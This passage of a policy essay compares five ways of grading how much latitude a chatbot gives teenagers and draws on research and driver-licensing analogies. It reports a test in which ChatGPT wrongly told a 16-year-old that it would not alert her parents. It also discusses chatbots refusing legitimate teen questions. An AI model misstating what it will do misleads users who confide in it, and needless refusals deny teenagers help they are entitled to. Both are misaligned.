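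Ford's results suggest that an alert will deter fewer teenagers if the company explains in advance when it would send one. But in one of the Institute's tests, ChatGPT told a tester using a linked 16-year-old's account that it would not contact the user's parents, although parental notifications were on. A teenager who believed that might disclose something she would otherwise have kept to herself, and then learn that OpenAI had alerted her mother. She would have good reason not to confide in a chatbot again, or perhaps in a counsellor who made a similar promise.

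False alarms do harm too, and nobody outside the companies seems to have counted them. The Institute designed its tests to find missed alerts. A company that made its alerts more sensitive would miss fewer emergencies, but it would also report more teenagers to their parents for writing a sad story or asking about a friend.

The parent may also be the source of the danger. One of the four teenagers in the alert test was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father. In her script, she fears he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure, but alerting her father might have been worse. Arif and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary advice. When a child's question suggested that a relative might be causing the harm, about a quarter of replies recommended turning to a parent or family member without excluding the relative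 who might be responsible.

A doctor who suspected abuse would normally contact child protection services before contacting the father. Altman's plan for ChatGPT was to try to contact the parents first, which is the wrong order for Amara.

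## Graded policies compared on the same cases

A company could use at least five ways to grade how much latitude its chatbot gives teenagers. It could go by a teenager's age, the subject she asks about, what she understands, or what her parents allow. It could also apply the same rules to all teenagers and vary how the chatbot answers, so that few subjects end in a refusal.

| Design | Input | Rule | Output |
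|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | Her age, to within a year or two | Fuller answers on some subjects from 16 | One of two sets of teen answers |
| Open topics | What she is asking for, and whether she is under 18 | Treat her as an adult if the topic is on a published list | An adult's answer or the ordinary teen answer |
| Competence check | Her replies to questions about this decision | Answer in full if she probably understands enough, given the possible harm and benefit | A full answer, a partial one or more explanation |
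| One teen tier | Whether she is under 18, and the chatbot's draft answer | Engage with nearly every subject, but remove what could do harm and add guidance | Usually a safe completion |
| Parental settings | A linked parent's choices | Follow them within limits that the company fixes | Anything from the strictest teen answer to the loosest |

For a fair comparison, suppose every design has the same minimum protections. No user of any age gets a workable method of suicide, and a user in immediate danger gets help before anything else.

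### Age bands

The simplest graded policy has two age bands, 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. Younger teenagers might get rules like OpenAI's current ones, while older teenagers might get, for example, fuller answers about alcohol or more help with dark fiction. The bands need not differ on every subject. Eating disorders often begin in the middle or late teens, so it would be odd to relax the rules on dieting at 16.

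No major AI company seems to have published separate content rules for younger and older teenagers, though OpenAI has come close to endorsing the idea. *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (OpenAI, 2026) says companies' policies should "reflect the developmental needs and capabilities of different age groups", but it asks only for age checks that separate teenagers from adults. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, quotes O'Leary as saying that the company wants to be "showing up with the right developmental stage", though a single tier treats ages 13 to 17 as one stage.

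Telling a model the user's age seems to improve its answers. In tests by Arif and colleagues, scores were 9.9 to 30.4 per cent higher when the instructions stated a child's age than when the prompt only implied that a child was asking. Those children were 7 to 11, however, and models may be less able to tailor an answer to a 16-year-old rather than a 15-year-old.

Murali and colleagues gave appropriate content the same weight for ages 12 to 14 and 15 to 17, at 10 per cent of the total score. For the older group, they raised the weight of respect for boundaries from 15 to 20 per cent and lowered that of emotional safety from 10 to 5. These weights are judgements about development, not measurements. They suggest that a second age band could change how a chatbot behaves towards teenagers without changing much of what it tells them.

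### Open topics

A company could instead publish a list of topics on which every teenager gets the answer an adult would get. It could start with the topics in American minor consent statutes, which include contraception, sexually transmitted infections, pregnancy, and treatment for drug and alcohol problems. It might add abuse and how to find a counsellor. The ordinary teen rules would apply to everything else.

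The list would work best if its entries described what the user is trying to do. An entry for "getting help with drug use" would cover a boy who wants to stop taking ketamine but not one who wants to take more of it.

No company seems to have published such a list for its chatbot, but OpenAI has published something like the reverse. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces six policies that other companies can use in their products. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviours, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods and services. OpenAI wrote each policy as a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download. A developer gives the model a policy and a piece of text, and it checks whether the text breaks the policy.

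The policies are open source, so a developer could write two versions of the policy on body ideals for two age bands, or add a policy listing questions that her chatbot must answer. That makes the set a useful starting point for any of the five designs, and OpenAI describes it as no more than that. As published, the policies help a developer find content to restrict, but not questions to answer. A carelessly written filter for sexual content might catch a question about the morning-after pill. None of the six policies is specifically about suicide or self-harm, so the developer would also need another rule for the 17-year-old's story.

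### A competence check

Nobody seems to have built a competence check for sensitive requests from teenagers. *SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the closest system, which infers a good deal about a teenager during a conversation but does not test what she understands.

The system has three parts. The first builds a profile of the user, including her age, school results, friends' influence, personality and current mood. The second compares the conversation with 36 descriptions of risks and decides which apply. If any do, the third rewrites her request to remove the risky assumption, adds guidance, and passes both to the chatbot. The chatbot then answers a slightly different question from the one she asked, which could confuse her if she does not know that the system rewrote it.

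Tan and colleagues tested the system with nine models, ten invented teenagers and 276 scripted conversations of three messages each. The average share of harmful replies fell from 17.1 to 5.3 per cent. Their results for one model, Llama-3.1-70B, show how much the profile contributed.

| Share of replies that were harmful (Llama-3.1-70B) | All three messages | Third message only |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.3% | 3.9% |
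| Without the profile | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Without the separate decision about which risks apply | 9.4% | 8.3% |

With no protection, about 18.4 per cent of this model's replies were harmful. Most of the improvement therefore came without a profile, although by the third message the profile roughly halved the remaining harm. In short exchanges, a company could get much of the benefit without recording anything about a girl's family or mood. The profile helps most in long conversations, but it would also collect the most information about her there.

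Tan and colleagues did not measure whether the system made answers less useful, and left that question for later work. No real teenagers took part in the study. Language models wrote and scored the replies, and people checked a sample of the scores.

### One teen tier

OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens puts everyone aged 13 to 17 in one tier and completely blocks a few kinds of request, such as romantic roleplay. A more open version would keep the single tier but let teenagers raise almost any subject. The chatbot would adjust the detail, warnings and suggestions of where to get help.

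The best-developed example is *CR4T*, short for Critique-and-Revise-for-Teenagers, which edits another model's answers. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier assigns the teenager's message to one of five areas: sex and boundaries, abusive language and social harm, self-harm and mental health, risky or illegal behaviour, and substance use.
2. The ordinary model writes an answer.
3. Detectors check whether that answer is unsafe or a refusal. If it is neither, the teenager gets it unchanged.
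4. If it is unsafe or a refusal, a model rewrites it, following one set of rules on what to remove and another on what to add.

For substance use, the rewriting rules remove advice on obtaining drugs, choosing doses and hiding drug use. They add health information without judgement, healthier ways of coping and, where relevant, a suggestion to seek support. If the original answer was a bare refusal, the teenager now gets something useful. But a strict rule against mentioning doses could remove a warning that a particular dose is dangerous.

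The researchers sent 513 prompts to each of four models and got 2,052 answers. The system normally rewrites only the answers with a problem, and the researchers compared this with rewriting every answer.

| | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 25 (1.2%) | 239 (11.7%) |
| Rewriting every answer | 15 (0.7%) | 187 (9.1%) |
| Rewriting only unsafe answers and refusals | 8 (0.4%) | 77 (3.8%) |

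Rewriting every answer did worse partly because some models refused more often when asked to revise their own acceptable answers. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 17 to 25 per cent. The selective version turned about two-thirds of the problem answers into safe ones that were not refusals, but its success rate ranged from 34 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B to 96 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B, so a company could not assume it would work equally well on its own model.

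Most of the prompts came from *MinorBench* and a similar benchmark. *MinorBench* counts any answer to its prompts as a failure, while *CR4T* counts any refusal as a failure. A rewritten answer can satisfy both aims by declining the harmful part and helping with the rest, but the figures do not show how many of the original refusals were unnecessary.

The system's classifier chose the right area about 85 per cent of the time, and when it chooses wrongly, the system applies the wrong rewriting rules. The tool that detected unsafe answers was not designed for teenagers. Two language models rated the rewritten answers as more constructive and informative than the originals, but their ratings agreed only moderately. The researchers have not tested the system with real teenagers or in long conversations. It also has no category for dieting or body image, so the 14-year-old's request would have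 to go into a category meant for something else.

How the chatbot words a refusal may matter too. Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta, has tested AI models for risks to young people. Drawing on that work, she reports in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that teenagers judge from the tone of a refusal whether they can confide in a system. She gives no figures, but her experience is a reason to judge this design by how its answers sound to teenagers as well as by what they leave out.

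### Parental settings

Ambrose wants parents to do most of the tailoring, and OpenAI already lets them do a little. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, a linked parent may be able to switch off the content protections, which also cover graphic violence and unhealthy dieting, but the other teen protections stay on.

Parents have less power over health questions. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent can disconnect a teenager's medical records but cannot stop the teenager from asking general questions about health. Without this limit, the 15-year-old's mother could block questions about contraception before her daughter needed to ask them.

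OpenAI tells the parent when a teenager unlinks their accounts, so a girl who wants to keep one question private may prefer to stay linked and ask another chatbot.

### The three cases

The answers depend on how a company drafts each design. The table assumes a cautious but reasonable version, in which the younger age band gets general facts about contraception but limited help with privacy.

| Design | 15, emergency contraception | 14, losing 10 kg in two weeks | 17, story with a suicide |
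|---|---|---|---|
| Age bands | Facts and a pharmacy, but little about confidential services | No plan, and an explanation of the danger | An adult's help |
| Open topics | An adult's answer, including confidential services | No plan, but full help with an eating problem | The ordinary teen rule, probably a refusal |
| Competence check | Facts and a pharmacy first, then questions before personal advice | Possibly a plan, if she passes | Help if she seems well, though her competence is beside the point |
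| One teen tier | Facts, confidential services and a suggestion to tell an adult she trusts | No plan, a question about her reasons and a route to a doctor | Help with the characters, family and aftermath |
| Parental settings | The standard teen answer, if parents cannot close health topics | No plan, if the company fixes that limit | Whatever the parent's setting allows |

For the 15-year-old, the designs differ mostly on privacy. Under each, the chatbot would tell her that the pill works better if taken early, but only the open list clearly includes confidential services in the answer. The single tier can include them too, as long as telling an adult is only a suggestion. The European blueprint says that chatbots should not encourage teenagers to keep secrets from trusted adults. Telling her that a clinic is confidential does not encourage secrecy, but a cautious developer might treat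 it as if it did.

The competence check may give a different result from the other policies for the 14-year-old, because she may be able to pass it by reciting the dangers of starvation. In the earlier worked example, a teenager who passed a check on a similar request had only a 59 per cent chance of being competent, below the 80 per cent threshold. A company that applied those figures here would withhold the plan even if she passed, so its only reason to run the check would be to find out what to explain to her.

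The policies differ most on the story. Fiction is not a health service, so a list modelled on consent statutes leaves it out, and the default rule applies. Age bands suit the writer best because she is 17. But a 15-year-old with the same story would get the stricter answer, so the abrupt change at a birthday moves from 18 to 16. A single tier would treat both writers alike, although its rewriting rules might produce an unsuitable reply. If *CR4T* classified the story as self-harm and the model had refused to help, the rewritten reply would validate the writer's distress and encourage her to seek support, even if she was well and only wanted help with a scene.

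Changing the ages in these cases shows how much each design depends on age. If the 15-year-old turned 16 tomorrow, only the age bands would be certain to change her answer. If the dieter were 17, no design should give her a plan just because she is older. If the writer were 13 instead of 17, the age bands would be stricter with her, and a parent might be too, but an open list that included fiction would give her the same help.

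### What driving licences show

Graduated driver licensing, which takes teenagers from a learner's permit through a restricted licence to a full one, is the best-measured graded system for this age group. Masten, Thomas and colleagues write in *Meta-analysis of graduated driver licensing laws* that it is meant to limit new drivers' exposure to high-risk situations while they gain experience. They pooled results from 14 studies and found crash rates about 16 per cent lower among 16-year-olds and 11 per cent lower among 17-year-olds.

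Other studies have broadly similar findings. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, a systematic review, concludes that the programmes work and that stricter ones seem to prevent more deaths. Public Health Law Research's *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* reports that the review covered 34 studies and found a median fall of 15.5 per cent in crashes among 16-year-olds.

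HealthDay's *Driving restrictions help prevent deadly crashes among 16 year olds* (2011) reports a study in which the strictest driving laws were associated with 26 per cent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but slightly more among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to avoid the staged restrictions, then started driving with little experience. A strict chatbot could have a similar effect if teenagers learned nothing about using AI for sensitive questions until all the limits were lifted.

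Researchers could measure these effects because the police record serious crashes, drivers' ages are known, and states adopted their laws at different times. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* used quarterly counts of drivers in fatal crashes from 1996 to 2007 and compared teenagers with drivers aged 30 to 59, whom the laws did not affect, to allow for other changes such as safer roads. Fatal crash rates among 15-to-17-year-olds were 30 per cent lower under laws rated good than under laws rated poor. ScienceBlog's *Graduated driver licensing reduces fatal crashes by 11 percent* describes another study, which compared 36 states that had graduated licensing with 7 that did not.

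Chatbot use has almost none of these advantages. Nobody keeps a public record of harm that follows a chatbot's answer, and companies often do not know which users are 16. A company may change its model and its teen rules for everyone in the same month, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Teenagers also use several chatbots, so one company's rule may only send them to another company's chatbot.

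To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 16 per cent fall in crashes between two groups of equal size, a study also needs roughly 560 crashes in the group without the law and 470 in the group with it. Road statistics easily provide that many, but nobody has nearly as many cases of harm that researchers can trace to a chatbot's answer.

A company could close part of the gap by introducing a new rule in some states a few months earlier than in others, publishing the dates and leaving the model unchanged in the meantime. Vaishnavi J also wants academic researchers to have access to platform data, since the number of messages a teenager sends does not show whether the answers helped. Researchers should also measure what teenagers lose under restrictions. Licensing studies count crashes but not the evening jobs that teenagers could not drive to, and a chatbot study that counted only harmful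 answers would nearly always make the strictest rules look best.

Some driver licensing programmes require teenagers to keep a clean record to advance, a rule that could do real damage if copied in a chatbot policy. The American road safety agency NHTSA reports in its *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws* (2015) that programmes with this rule had crash rates 21 per cent lower among 16-year-olds. Those programmes included other restrictions, so nobody can tell how much the rule contributed. With a chatbot, a girl who lost latitude because she had once mentioned self-harm would learn not to mention it again.

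More direct evidence supports a limit on passengers. Allowing no more than one teenage passenger for at least six months was associated with 20 per cent fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds carrying passengers, which fits the research on risk-taking in front of friends. The limit restricts the most dangerous conditions but still lets the teenager drive. Of the five chatbot designs, the single teen tier is the most similar, because it removes the dangerous part of an answer but still lets the teenager discuss the subject.

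### Mistakes, privacy and audits

Wrongful restriction means withholding an answer that would have helped a teenager, and wrongful permission means giving her one that harms her. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has tested the five designs against each other.

| Design | Wrongful restriction | Wrongful permission | Privacy | Predictability | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
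| Age bands | Mature 15-year-olds | Vulnerable 16-year-olds | Needs a fairly exact age | High, if the age is right | Easy |
| Open topics | Harmless requests not on the list | Harmful requests worded to fit the list | Needs no more than a line at 18 | High | Easy |
| Competence check | Teenagers who are nervous or write poorly | Fluent, coached or ill teenagers | Analyses her answers and possibly her life | Low | Hard |
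| One teen tier | Older teenagers who need more detail | Teenagers who ignore the warnings | Needs no more than a line at 18 | Medium | Medium |
| Parental settings | Teenagers with strict or abusive parents | Teenagers with careless parents | Links her account to a parent's | Varies by family | Easy for settings, hard for parents' choices |

Age bands and open topics are easy to audit because an outsider can open test accounts, send the same prompts and compare the replies with published rules. The Youth AI Safety Institute used this method to show that ChatGPT treated 13- and 17-year-olds alike. A single tier is harder to audit because someone has to judge whether each partial answer was good enough. Auditing a competence check would require knowing which users were competent, and even clinicians disagree about borderline patients.

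A teenager can plan around a predictable rule. If she knows that the chatbot will always answer questions about contraception, she can turn to it first on a Saturday night. If the chatbot checks her competence before answering, she may spend ten minutes on its questions and still not get the advice, without knowing that she was being assessed or which reply counted against her.

With parental settings, some mistakes happen where the company can't see them. A father who knows his daughter well may judge the story better than any model could, but an abusive father may use the same control to keep her from asking for help. The company can prevent the worst misuse by keeping health, abuse and crisis support outside parents' control, though that amounts to adding an open list.

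The competence check is the weakest of the five ways to decide who gets an answer, because it requires the most information and its mistakes are the hardest to find. It could still be useful after the answer, to show what the chatbot should explain again.

### The case for one line at 18

The best argument for a single age cutoff is that companies can reliably separate most teenagers from most adults, but not 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds. A single cutoff also requires only one fact about each user. Ambrose proposes that parents supply it through the device, so that users don't have to give the chatbot a picture of their face, a passport or a personality profile.

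A single age cutoff at 18 is also hard to manipulate. A teenager can lie about her age, but she cannot get past the cutoff by sounding mature, because nobody has to judge how mature she seems. This protects a Black 14-year-old whom a biased model would treat as older than she is. The cutoff also treats people equally over time, since everyone has to wait until the same age.

Each added tier means more rules to test. If a company applies the same rules to all teenagers, ten sensitive subjects give it ten teen rules to test. Two age bands would make twenty, and a competence check with three possible results would instead make thirty. After its launch, ChatGPT for Teens, which had a single tier, gave no crisis resource in about a quarter of the cases where psychiatrists thought one was needed. OpenAI could reasonably decide to get one set of rules right before it writes several.

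The research so far supports this caution. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most of the risks, researchers had only proposed protections. They had built few of them and evaluated even fewer, and they often measured technical performance rather than whether young people were safer. A company that introduced graded latitude now would be adding another untested protection, or removing one, with little chance of noticing if the change went wrong.

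These are strong reasons against a competence check, and fairly strong reasons against age bands while companies can only guess users' ages. They do not show how strict the rules for under-18s should be. A company could keep a single cutoff at 18 and still give every teenager the answer an adult would get about emergency contraception, because the open list requires no further information about the user. It could also help all teenagers with fiction as long as the story kept the method vague.

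With the line at 18, a 13-year-old writer is still treated the same as a 17-year-old. That matters less if both get a good answer, but some subjects, such as explicit sex in a novel, may call for different treatment at the two ages. California's device law will weaken the practical objection to a second line, because one of its age brackets begins at 16 and companies will receive a rough age for many teenagers whether or not they plan to use it. The brackets will be only as accurate as the dates parents enter, so a company should check them against a sample of verified ages before relying on them for anything important.
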